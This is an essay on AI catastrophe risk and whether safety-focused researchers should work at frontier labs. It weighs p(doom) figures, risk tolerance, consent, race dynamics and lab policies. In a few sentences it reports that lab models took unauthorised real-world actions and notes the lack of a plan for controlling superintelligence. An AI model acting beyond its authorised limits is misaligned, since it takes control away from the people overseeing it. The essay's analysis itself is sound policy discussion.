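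People who put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.1 percent have almost nothing to gain from a pause, whatever else they believe, and would give up the benefits of AI by pausing. For people who put it at 99 percent, a pause can hardly make matters worse and might make them much better.

People who estimate a 20 percent chance of catastrophe could think that a pause would remove the danger entirely, or that it would make catastrophe certain, perhaps by handing the lead to someone reckless. Their overall estimate does not settle whether a pause is good or bad. With Ben's 25 percent chance of a pause, the risk in the middle row could still be anything from 0 to 80 percent if the pause happened.

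The size of the overall risk also affects how much effort the problem deserves. *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, a forum post, argues that even a 1 percent chance would make AI the greatest existential risk, so finding the exact figure between 1 and 99 would change little. A commenter who works on setting priorities replied that the opposite was true. In their experience, such estimates determine budgets and how long companies will delay a release to test it.

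The commenter seems right about budgets, at least for work that removes a share of the risk. A project that would eliminate a tenth of the risk removes 2 percentage points if the total is 20 percent but only 0.1 if it is 1 percent, so it could justify up to twenty times as much money in the first case. If the project would remove the same number of points either way, the total makes no difference. Another comment under the post confuses proportional changes with changes in points. It treats a cut from 10 percent to 1 and a cut from 99 percent to 90 as both making the future ten times as valuable. Only the second multiplies the chance of survival by ten, from 1 percent to 10; the first raises it from 90 percent to 99. But both add 9 points, so they do the same amount of good if the future is equally valuable once people survive.

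The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, modelled a benevolent planner who acts for all of humankind. Their planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction even when that risk was low. This result supports spending more on safety than the world does now, which both Ann and Ben could welcome, but it does not help either of them choose between a lab and a campaign.

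### Whether a high risk rules out building anyway

Many people consider this sort of calculation irrelevant. They would say that building a technology with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone is wrong, whatever the alternatives. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, comes close to this view in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to researchers at the labs. He writes that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". He grants that there are real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack, but asks those who put safety first to leave.

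A rule that no level of total risk is acceptable can't guide an individual. Ann faces a risk of about 20 percent whether she joins a lab, joins a campaign or does neither, so the rule rejects all of her options, and she still has to pick one. Hinton's remark that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing applies to passengers who can choose not to board. One person can't avoid the risk from AI by taking no part, since an AI that killed everyone would kill that person too.

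The world as a whole may have the option of not building superintelligence, which makes the objection to building it much stronger. Growiec and Prettner's planner has no rivals, and may prefer not to develop AI that outperforms people at all economically valuable work if the risk can't be brought to zero. Carlsmith thinks that medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the danger of building superintelligence, and that the only viable justification is that somebody else may build it anyway. Any defence of building it therefore has to address the alternatives, and a lab that cites only the benefits has not answered the objection.

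Bengio's letter also compares options. He argues that safety work at the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He says LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, and others like it need time and people. These are claims about where a researcher would do the most good. Ann could use them to add a third option to the formula, and she might change her mind.

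People can also object to taking part. Many believe it is wrong to help impose a deadly risk on others who never agreed to it, even if refusing would change nothing. A soldier may refuse to join a firing squad that will shoot the prisoner anyway. The formula leaves out this principle because it includes only changes in the risk. Carlsmith takes the principle seriously and treats it as a further question after the consequences. He has a fairly strong intuition that it is permissible for some safety researchers to work at AI companies, but he doesn't argue the point in full, and people with the opposite intuition have little reason to give it up.

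Somebody who thinks that taking part in AI development is wrong in itself might refuse to work at a lab as firmly at a 2 percent chance of catastrophe as at 20 percent. Two people with the same estimate and predictions could therefore make different choices because only one of them holds this principle. They might also disagree about what counts as taking part, since a researcher who tests a model for dangerous behaviour has a different role from one who makes it more capable.

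Bengio's own experience gives another reason to be wary of the calculation. He writes that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing the work he loved. People at labs can make the same mistake when they estimate how much good their jobs do, and they also have salaries and shares to protect. Ann's choice depends on her guess that she can cut the no-pause risk by a whole point. If the true figure were a tenth of a point, her lab work would be worth 0.095 points, compared with 0.1 for campaigning, and she should leave.

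## How much risk is worth accepting

Ann and Ben would accept the same amount of risk in return for AI's benefits, but real people may differ. Two people who agree that superintelligence carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe could still disagree about whether its benefits are worth that risk.

Two people with similar estimates of AI catastrophe may disagree about whether to accept the risk. The one who would accept it may expect greater benefits from AI, such as cures for most diseases where the other expects better software. Or both may expect the same cures, but one is more willing to risk what humanity already has to get them, which is a difference in risk tolerance. Expected benefits are forecasts, so better evidence about AI could change them without changing anyone's risk tolerance.

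### Building or never building

The simplest choice is between building superintelligence now and never building it. Let the future without it be worth 1, the future after a success be worth V, and a catastrophe be worth nothing. If p is the chance of catastrophe, building has an expected value of (1 − p) × V. It beats never building when:

(1 − p) × V > 1, which means p < 1 − 1/V

If success would make the future 25 percent better, V is 1.25 and the break-even risk is 20 percent, rising to 50 percent if success would make the future twice as good. Someone who refuses a 10 percent risk on these terms must think that success would improve the future by less than about 11 percent.

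The usual analogies for AI risk differ mainly in V. Hinton's passengers could wait for another bus, so they gain almost nothing by boarding the dangerous one, and hardly any risk is acceptable. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) prefers to compare AI to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average and will all eventually die without a medical revolution. If superintelligence made everyone as unlikely to die as a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. That would make V 35 and the break-even risk 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33 percent.

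These thresholds treat 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people feel that way, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Economists allow for this by counting each extra year a little less than the one before. With the typical figure he takes from health economics, a doubled lifespan is only about 1.67 times as good, and the break-even risk for doubling it falls from 50 percent to 40, with no change in the forecast. But the same adjustment lowers the threshold for 1,400 years only from 97 percent to 93, so ordinary caution makes little difference when the possible gain is that large.

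### Money and years of life

Whether a risk of 10 to 25 percent is worth taking can depend on whether AI would make people richer or keep them alive. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones compared a world whose economy grows by 2 percent a year with one where AI raises growth to 10 percent but might kill everyone when people first switch it on. He calculated the highest chance of extinction that a planner acting for everybody should accept.

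How much risk is worth accepting depends on the planner's risk aversion, which determines how quickly extra income loses its value. When risk aversion is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, so life can keep getting better without limit. At 2 or 3, wellbeing approaches a ceiling, and people who are fairly well off have little left to gain. Jones estimated how good life is now from the value Americans put on avoiding death, which implies that a year of life is worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year.

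| Risk aversion | AI raises growth to 10% | AI gives unlimited income at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Two planners who both put the risk at 20 percent and both expect 10 percent growth can choose opposite strategies solely because their risk tolerance differs. A planner with a risk aversion of 1 would build, while one with a risk aversion of 2 would refuse.

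That disagreement disappears in the last column, where all three planners would accept a 25 percent risk. Halving the death rate in Jones's model raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and the benefit of extra years of life isn't capped the way the benefit of extra income is. For people whose estimates lie between 10 and 25 percent, what they believe about medicine can matter more than their attitude to risk.

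Amodei's case for AI depends heavily on medicine. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. His father's death is good evidence that a few years of medical progress can decide whether somebody lives, but it is weaker evidence for building superintelligence, because researchers found that cure without it. Less capable AI, which the superintelligence statement would leave legal, might find many other cures.

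Growiec and Prettner reach much stricter thresholds than Jones. In their main example, AI raises growth to 30 percent, the planner's risk aversion is 1.5, and each year counts 3 percent less than the year before. The planner would then accept at most a 0.28 percent chance of immediate extinction. (The paper's text gives 0.0028 percent, but its table gives a probability of 0.0028.) With a risk aversion of 1, the limit rises to 45 percent.

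Much of this strictness comes from how they measure how well off people are today. Their tables imply that people consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive. A planner with a risk aversion of 1.5 would then consider life more than 99 percent as good as it could ever be, and would see almost nothing to gain from taking a risk. In Jones's model, with a risk aversion of 2, life today is about 86 percent as good as money could make it. If poverty still leaves a lot to improve, Jones's thresholds are more trustworthy.

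Growiec and Prettner also point out that Altman, Amodei and Musk have estimated the risk at about 10 to 25 percent and kept building AI. They expect a few political leaders and heads of labs to make the decision for everyone, and judge from these people's public appearances and careers that they have "exceptionally low aversion to existential risk". But they add that competition or geopolitics might force a leader to continue. A leader under that pressure would keep building even if averse to the risk, so we can't infer leaders' attitudes to risk just from their labs' continued work.

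### Building now or later

For most people who want AI development stopped, the choice is between building superintelligence now and building it later. The statement that Hinton signed would lift its prohibition once certain conditions were met, and Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building it after a very long delay. Opponents also don't have to think the benefits are small. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty, lists the loss of beneficial AI among its drawbacks.

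Suppose a delay would cut the risk from 20 percent to 15, but would also destroy some fraction d of the value of success, because some people would die before the benefits arrived. Building now is better when:

0.80 × V > 0.85 × V × (1 − d)

V is on both sides and cancels out, which leaves d > 1 − 0.80/0.85, or about 5.9 percent. This threshold is the same whether success would make the future twice as good or a thousand times as good. Someone who wants to hurry because AI's benefits are enormous still has to explain what share of them a delay would lose. Similarly, in Bostrom's more detailed models, once life after superintelligence is much better than life now, improving it further hardly changes the best launch date.

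For people alive today, the main loss from delay is that some will die waiting. Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, just under 0.8 percent of the world's population. At that rate, a delay would have to last more than seven years before 5.9 percent of the people who might have benefited had died. A shorter delay that cut the risk by five percentage points would be worth the lives lost.

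Bostrom's own models usually favour shorter waits. If the risk starts at 20 percent and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year, his basic timing model gives a best wait of about eight months. But he assumes a constant death rate, which has to be 2.5 percent a year to give people an average of 40 more years. That is more than three times the real rate. With today's death rate, his formula gives a wait of about 11 years, or somewhat less if the rate rises as today's population ages. He says the models don't support any particular policy on their own.

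A delay might also become permanent, which Bostrom lists among the dangers of a pause. If success would make the future a thousand times better, a 6 percent chance of never building outweighs the five-point cut in risk. If success would make it only 25 percent better, never building is no worse than building now at a 20 percent risk, so the chance of a permanent pause is no reason to hurry. The size of the benefits therefore matters again to people who fear that a pause would become permanent.

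The harm from delay also depends on whose interests count. If humanity could last for millions of years, waiting a decade loses a negligible share of the future, and almost any reduction in risk is worth the wait. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of his 2026 paper. When he included them in 2003, he concluded that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction. Somebody who cares only about their own survival has more reason to hurry. *A simple model of AI deployment risk* (2021) found that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people should be willing to accept more.

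A company can also lose far more from a delay than the world does. If a rival launches a year earlier, patients still get cures from the rival, but the slower company may lose most of its profits. Its managers could be as cautious as anyone and still have much more reason to hurry.

### Who may accept the risk

All these calculations treat humanity as one person deciding for themselves. A mountaineer may accept a 10 percent chance of dying on a climb, but that doesn't entitle them to impose the same risk on a stranger.

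In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge to save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would say no. The driver at least asks his passengers, while Altman has asked almost none of the people whose lives his products might endanger. Anthropic plans to warn potential investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, but those who decline to buy shares would still be exposed to the risk.

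People differ widely in how much risk they would accept. According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest acceptable chance of extinction from AI a person's "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2 percent. Häggström declines to give a figure for himself, but says it is far below the present risk, which he thinks is well above 10 percent. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

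Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they operate. In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom and Amodei, Häggström accepts that this rule can't simply be extended to the whole world, because one objector could then block any project that affects everyone. He asks instead for collective consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. The superintelligence statement's condition of "strong public buy-in" is similar but vaguer.

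Supporters of faster development can reply that a delay would also lead to the deaths of people who never agreed to it. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch. A healthy majority that voted to wait would be forcing them to wait too. A rule against imposing deadly risks on people without their consent would therefore forbid both building and waiting, since neither has everyone's consent.

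This reply shows that a pause also needs a justification, but it doesn't give a company the right to make the choice. Sick people can vote, and an AI that killed everyone would kill them too. Many people also think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, and would give more weight to a death caused by a company's AI than to one from cancer. That distinction gives less support to a government ban on AI, because a ban would block a possible cure rather than merely fail to provide one.

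Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He expects most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but if he is right, a world vote would stop the labs under any of the estimates between 10 and 25 percent. Two people could therefore agree about the risk, and be equally willing to take it themselves, but still disagree about whether a lab may take it on everyone's behalf.

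### Whether builders accept more risk

Most of the builders who have spoken about it don't describe a 10 or 20 percent chance of catastrophe as an acceptable risk given AI's benefits, though we would expect them to if they simply had a high risk tolerance. Nanda called even 10 percent "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said in the same series of videos that the labs were racing "kind of blindfolded". He thought nobody knew whether the result would be a cure for cancer, the loss of every job or the death of everyone. Amodei calls building AI too fast "reckless".

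Musk comes closest to accepting the risk, since he has more or less reconciled himself to the chance that AI turns out badly. But he also believes he couldn't stop it, and people can resign themselves to something unavoidable without deciding that the benefits are worth the risk.

Amodei argues that not building AI would either deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. The loss of benefits could justify accepting some risk, while the concern about authoritarian governments implies that Anthropic could not avoid the risk by refusing to build. His published estimates don't show how much each reason matters to him. For that, we would need to know what chance of catastrophe he would accept if everyone else were certain to stop.

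Carlsmith comes nearer to answering that question. Although he works at Anthropic, he doesn't think the benefits of building superintelligence would currently justify the danger if nobody else were going to build it. His view and Nanda's suggest that at least some people at the labs tolerate no more risk than their critics do, and stay because they don't think leaving would remove the risk.

People who work at labs have an incentive to sound cautious, so what they say about risk is weaker evidence than what they would give up to reduce it. Irving thinks the companies could slow down without waiting for one another. If he is right, the companies are choosing to accept at least part of the risk, however high their employees say it is.

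## The belief that others would build it anyway

The usual answer to Irving is that a company that stopped would only hand its place to somebody worse. The argument goes:

1. If we stop, others will reach the same capability about as soon.
2. Those others will be less careful than we are.
3. Our taking part does little to speed up the race.
4. So if we stop, the risk will stay the same or rise.

Two people who both put the risk of AI catastrophe at 20 percent may disagree about working at an AI lab simply because only one of them believes that others would build the technology anyway.

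### Who makes the argument

Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, gave a short version of this argument in September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned. Writing in a personal capacity, Marks said developers continue despite the danger because they have commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing less responsible developers who would abuse the technology or build it less safely. Only the second reason could justify building, and commercial incentives would keep a company going even if the argument were false.

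According to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns* (2026), Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. He asked researchers at the labs whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, written by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark in June 2026, applies the argument to a whole company. They write that one lab could pause immediately, but that this "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that the world lacks. They expect Anthropic would slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Commentators at Lawfare agreed that a single lab's pause would accomplish little.

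The same "collective action problem", as Anthropic calls it, led the company to revise its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Since 2023, according to GovAI, Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The revision dropped that promise.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post announcing the new policy. It said that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to build the strictest protections alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

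Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its best model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors at the frontier can make such a case, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation the argument is about.

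### Whether others would get there as soon

Rivals would probably carry on if one lab stopped. The week Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Small slowdowns by one company also seem to delay dangerous capabilities very little. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, gives an estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He estimates that delaying one large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, puts off dangerous capabilities by two or three days. A lab that stopped all its research would cause a longer delay.

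"About as soon" could still mean several months, and some people who want careful labs to stay in the race are counting on those months. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) describes a plan that the blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep open, in which the most careful companies would build up a lead, pause together when AI was about to become really dangerous, and use the lead to make it safe. If those companies left the race instead, the world would gain a delay roughly as long as that lead. A lead too short for their leaving to matter would therefore be too short to do much good if they stayed. The plan could still be better than leaving because a careful company would finish the work, but that advantage would come from the company's care rather than its speed.

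A lab could also stop temporarily. Irving (2026) proposes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a lab halt its capability research, move the staff to safety and products, and resume training if nobody follows. The forum post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* suggests a three-month pause and predicts that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would face enormous pressure to join. One commenter replied that a company can do this only once, and that it would very probably fail to cause a global pause. Nobody has tested either prediction, but a lab that resumed after three months would fall behind far less than one that stopped permanently.

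### Whether they would be less careful

Coxon's resignation somewhat supports the idea that labs differ. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and he had little reason to flatter Anthropic by comparison, since he had just left it in protest. But he also wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, so Anthropic's staff may understand the danger better without building AI much more safely.

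The leading labs' written policies look fairly similar. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first one. The labs have also had similar failures. Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing models that took unauthorised actions in the real world.

Defenders of the argument may have other rivals in mind, such as Meta, Musk's company or Chinese developers. But *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* considers them unlikely to catch up much in three months. If the nearest rivals are about as careful as Anthropic and the careless ones are well behind, no rival fits both of the first two premises.

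Care also matters only if alignment falls in a middle range of difficulty, where a careful lab would succeed and a careless one would fail. The same post argues that if a clever enough AI can solve the problem, whichever company leads will use one to solve it, since no company wants to lose control of its own system. If the problem is extremely hard, every company will fail. Samin, in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, asks what good it does for Anthropic to build a system that kills everyone slightly before OpenAI would have. The middle range probably exists, but nobody knows how wide it is, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence is a reason to think that even the careful lab might fail.

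### Whether taking part speeds up the race

A lab's rivals have their own investors, customers and chips, so they would race without it, though perhaps more slowly. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he thinks Anthropic's record justifies its strategy, partly because a leading company can raise its rivals' safety standards. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes rivals more likely to race as well. If so, a lab's decision to race partly determines its rivals' speed, so the lab can't excuse that decision by treating their speed as fixed.

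A little experimental evidence supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired more than 300 people in a race game. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. Seeing the opponent choose Unsafe nearly doubled a player's odds of choosing it next, at least when the player had just chosen Safe and the race was level. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks.

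The researchers found these patterns only after their planned tests had shown no significant effects. They had expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was higher, and had expected players' measured attitudes to risk to predict their choices. The players also risked only a private loss, whereas an AI catastrophe would hit everybody. The results suggest that one competitor's recklessness can spread to another, but we can't infer from them how much faster OpenAI goes because Anthropic exists.

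### When leaving raises the risk

Full replaceability means that if a lab leaves, somebody equally careful does the same work at the same time. In that case, it makes no difference whether the lab leaves or stays. A lab has a reason to stay only if its replacement would work about as fast but less carefully.

Partial replaceability is more realistic. Suppose that Cedar, an invented lab, is one of the careful developers. If it stays, the chance that a careless developer builds superintelligence first is 40 percent. If it leaves, that chance rises to 60 percent, but frontier capabilities arrive three months later. AI from a careful developer has a 15 percent chance of causing catastrophe, compared with 25 percent for AI from a careless one.

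With Cedar in the race, the risk is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 25 = 19 percent. Without it, and before counting the delay, the risk is 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 25 = 21 percent. Leaving therefore adds 2 percentage points, and the three extra months have to remove more than 2 points to make up for it, or about 0.67 points a month. In general, leaving lowers the risk when:

months of delay × points removed per month > rise in the careless share × extra risk from carelessness

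| What someone believes about Cedar leaving | Added by careless developers | Removed by the delay | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months' delay, worth 0.2 points a month | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.6 | Up 1.4 points |
| Three months' delay, worth 1 point a month | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 3 | Down 1 point |
| As in the first row, but carelessness adds only 2 points of risk | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.6 | Down 0.2 points |
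| No delay, and an equally careful replacement | 0 | 0 | None |

People who agree that Cedar's exit would delay frontier AI by three months can still disagree about whether it should leave. One may think three months of safety research is worth little, and another may doubt that careful labs are much safer than careless ones.

The result also depends on what happens to the lab's staff and computers. If a rival hires the staff and rents the computers, the delay shrinks. If the staff move to safety research, as in Irving's version, each month of delay should be worth more.

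### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats the care that AI developers take as a result of competition. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a number µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the team's safety level. When µ is large, capability affects who wins more than cutting corners does.

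Teams also feel some enmity, e, towards one another, ranging from 0, where they don't mind who succeeds, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Marks's developers, who fear that a rival would abuse the technology, have high enmity in this sense.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth its safety times e. In return it faces extra danger in the races it would have won anyway, which are 1 in n of them. The gain and the loss balance when:

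safety = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, two teams take full precautions. Five teams each choose a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The paper's formulas give these risks for the same values of µ and e:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
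| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information usually raises the risk because some teams learn that they need to cut corners to win. A weak team learns that it has little chance of winning safely, and a leader with a rival close behind learns that it can't take many precautions without risking its lead. However, more teams can make the race safer when skill matters very much and teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and adding teams makes a weak one less likely to win. With µ at 8, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2.1 percent to 1.6 percent. If enmity and µ are both low, knowing every team's capability can also be safer than each team knowing only its own.

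The formulas also give the average risk after one of five teams leaves a race in which every team's capability is known. If the leader leaves, the risk stays at 67 percent, because the new leader's margin over the next team is on average as large as the old leader's was. Anthropic's statement that a lone pause would only change the front-runner is correct in this version of the model. But if the second-place team leaves, the average risk falls to about 38 percent, because the leader's nearest remaining rival is further behind. So a lab that isn't in front may reduce the risk more by leaving than the leader would.

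In this version, no team's exit raises the average risk, because Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same values and differ only in capability. That assumption leaves out the careless rival that the labs worry about, so the model can't refute the second premise. But it suggests that what looks like a careless character may partly be the effect of a close race.

In a newer model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and makes disaster more likely once somebody succeeds. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. So a company's decision to keep building is poor evidence that it expects a good result.

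### Every lab can say this

According to Semafor, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' input. Amodei applies the same argument to countries when he rejects an American pause without China. He calls the chances of China joining "very low", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). If every lab keeps building because it believes the others are less careful, most of them are wrong about at least one competitor.

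Vitalik Buterin makes this objection to Alexander's plan. He finds it almost the same as an American entrepreneur's openly domineering case for winning the race, since each side believes that it is good and should therefore speed up. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Alexander replied that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. In the reply, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he also accepted that the careful companies might fail to pause.

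Even if every lab makes this argument, some could be right, because a lab doesn't have to be the most careful, only more careful than whoever would take its place. If we ranked five labs by care, four could truthfully point to a less careful one. But those four would then be racing because of the fifth, and each would add to the pressure on the others. The argument also doesn't justify refusing a pause that all five would keep, because it applies only to a lab stopping alone.

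But the symmetry should make each lab less confident. Suppose Cedar thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it is more careful than its replacement and a 20 percent chance that it is less careful, with a difference of 10 points of risk either way. Its expected advantage is then 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points. Leaving would add 1.2 points of risk instead of 2, and the delay would need to remove only 0.4 points a month to offset that. If Cedar can't tell which of them is more careful, its expected advantage is zero and it loses its case for staying.

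Outsiders have even less reason to accept the claim, since a careless lab would make it too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the burden of proof on the builders, writing in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that people need "a damn good reason" to keep building something that might kill everyone. A lab could meet that burden with evidence about its rivals, but its good intentions wouldn't be enough.

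### Evidence that would settle it

To test the first premise, we would need to know when each lab's best internal model reached the same score on the same tests. Release dates are a poor substitute, because companies hold models back for different lengths of time. Anthropic reports that the length of software tasks that models can reliably complete has doubled about every four months. At that rate, a lab with a three-month lead would have a model that can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as its rival's model can. But METR, which measures these task lengths, found in 2026 that one Anthropic model was already near the limit of what METR's tests could measure.

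The leading lab's lead over its rivals is only a first estimate of how long its exit would delay the frontier. The delay would be longer if rivals copy the leader's methods or work faster because they are competing with it. We could learn more by watching what rivals do when a lab stops. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training in 2026 while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. Records from those weeks could show whether competitors slowed down, carried on or sped up. If the frontier also advanced at the same rate during longer pauses, the first premise would be much stronger.

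Testing the second premise requires comparing what labs do. Outside evaluators could run the same tests for dangerous behaviour on each company's unreleased models, count serious incidents relative to usage, and check how often a company delayed a profitable model over a safety problem. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with the outside evaluators it promised to admit in September. Evaluators would need the same access at rival labs, including the one most likely to take over the lead. If the labs differed little, a lab could no longer justify staying on the grounds that it is more careful.

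Publishing this evidence could change the race. In the example with two teams, telling both how capable each team is raises the risk from 0 to 42 percent. But that figure is an average, and a leader that learned it was far enough ahead would take full precautions. Anthropic has likewise promised to delay if it has clear evidence of a significant lead, so the effect of publishing would depend on how close the race is.

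## Confidence in one's own influence on the outcome

Even if rivals would build the same AI without Anthropic, the company could still lower the risk by changing how those rivals build it. A person or company can be replaceable, meaning that others would do the same work in their absence, and still have influence through what their presence changes. For example, an AI developer whose technical work others could easily do can still be hard to replace as an advocate for safety.

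Suppose an engineer named Dana writes training code at a lab and warns her managers when a model looks dangerous. Compared with leaving her job unfilled, her code adds 10 units of risk and her warnings remove 5, for a net increase of 5. If she left, the lab would hire someone whose code adds 9 units and whose rare warnings remove only 1, for a net increase of 8. The risk is therefore 3 units lower if she stays. But if the lab couldn't fill her job, her leaving would lower the risk by 5 units.

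### The Race to the Top

Amodei makes a similar case for a whole company. In his November 2026 essay, he argues that the risk of disaster depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and isn't fixed like the odds in a roll of "grim cosmic dice". For example, a developer's safeguards affect whether a terrorist can use a model to make a weapon, and careful training affects whether people lose control of it. He writes that with the right choices, people can make the risks "very small".

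That is consistent with his 25 percent estimate of the chance of things going really badly, because he may doubt that people will choose well. If good choices led to a 5 percent risk and bad ones to a 45 percent risk, and both were equally likely, the overall risk would be 25 percent.

Campaigners for a pause also believe that choices affect the risk, since halting is a choice. They part with Amodei over his next claim, that a careful company at the frontier makes the other companies more careful. He calls this the "Race to the Top", and describes several ways it works:

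- Anthropic publishes its safety techniques, and other companies can adopt them.
- Responsible practices attract talented staff. When a candidate accepts a job because of some practice X, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always "become much more interested in X".
- Customers and the media sometimes put similar pressure on rivals.
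- Anthropic shares detailed analyses of the risks, which help the public and governments to oversee the whole industry.

The recruitment step is the most specific, and it depends on candidates reporting their reasons honestly. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that candidates may cite X to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much X matters to recruits. He still expects the effects to be good most of the time.

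Amodei admits that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, though he adds in a footnote that it also works from behind, less powerfully. Since leading also speeds up the field, whether a careful company should lead depends on how much risk the extra speed adds. Suppose a company that led would persuade its rivals to cut the risk by 3 points, but would also bring dangerous AI four months closer. If it followed closely behind instead, it would cut the risk by only 2 points, but would bring dangerous AI only one month closer. Leading would then be safer only if the three extra months of acceleration added less than 1 point of risk.

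| | If a month of delay is worth 0.2 points | If a month of delay is worth 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Leading | 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 points safer | 3 − 2 = 1 point safer |
| Following closely | 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 points safer | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 points safer |

In this example, leading is better only if a month of delay is worth less than a third of a point. So two people who agree on how strongly Anthropic influences its rivals could still disagree about whether it should try to be first.

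### What rivals copied

Rivals copied Anthropic's written safety policy. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and by early 2026 GovAI counted 11 other companies with similar frameworks. Laws in California, New York and the European Union then built on the idea. Anthropic also reports that some companies now use filters like its own to block help with biological weapons. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that other companies have adopted aspects of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written set of principles.

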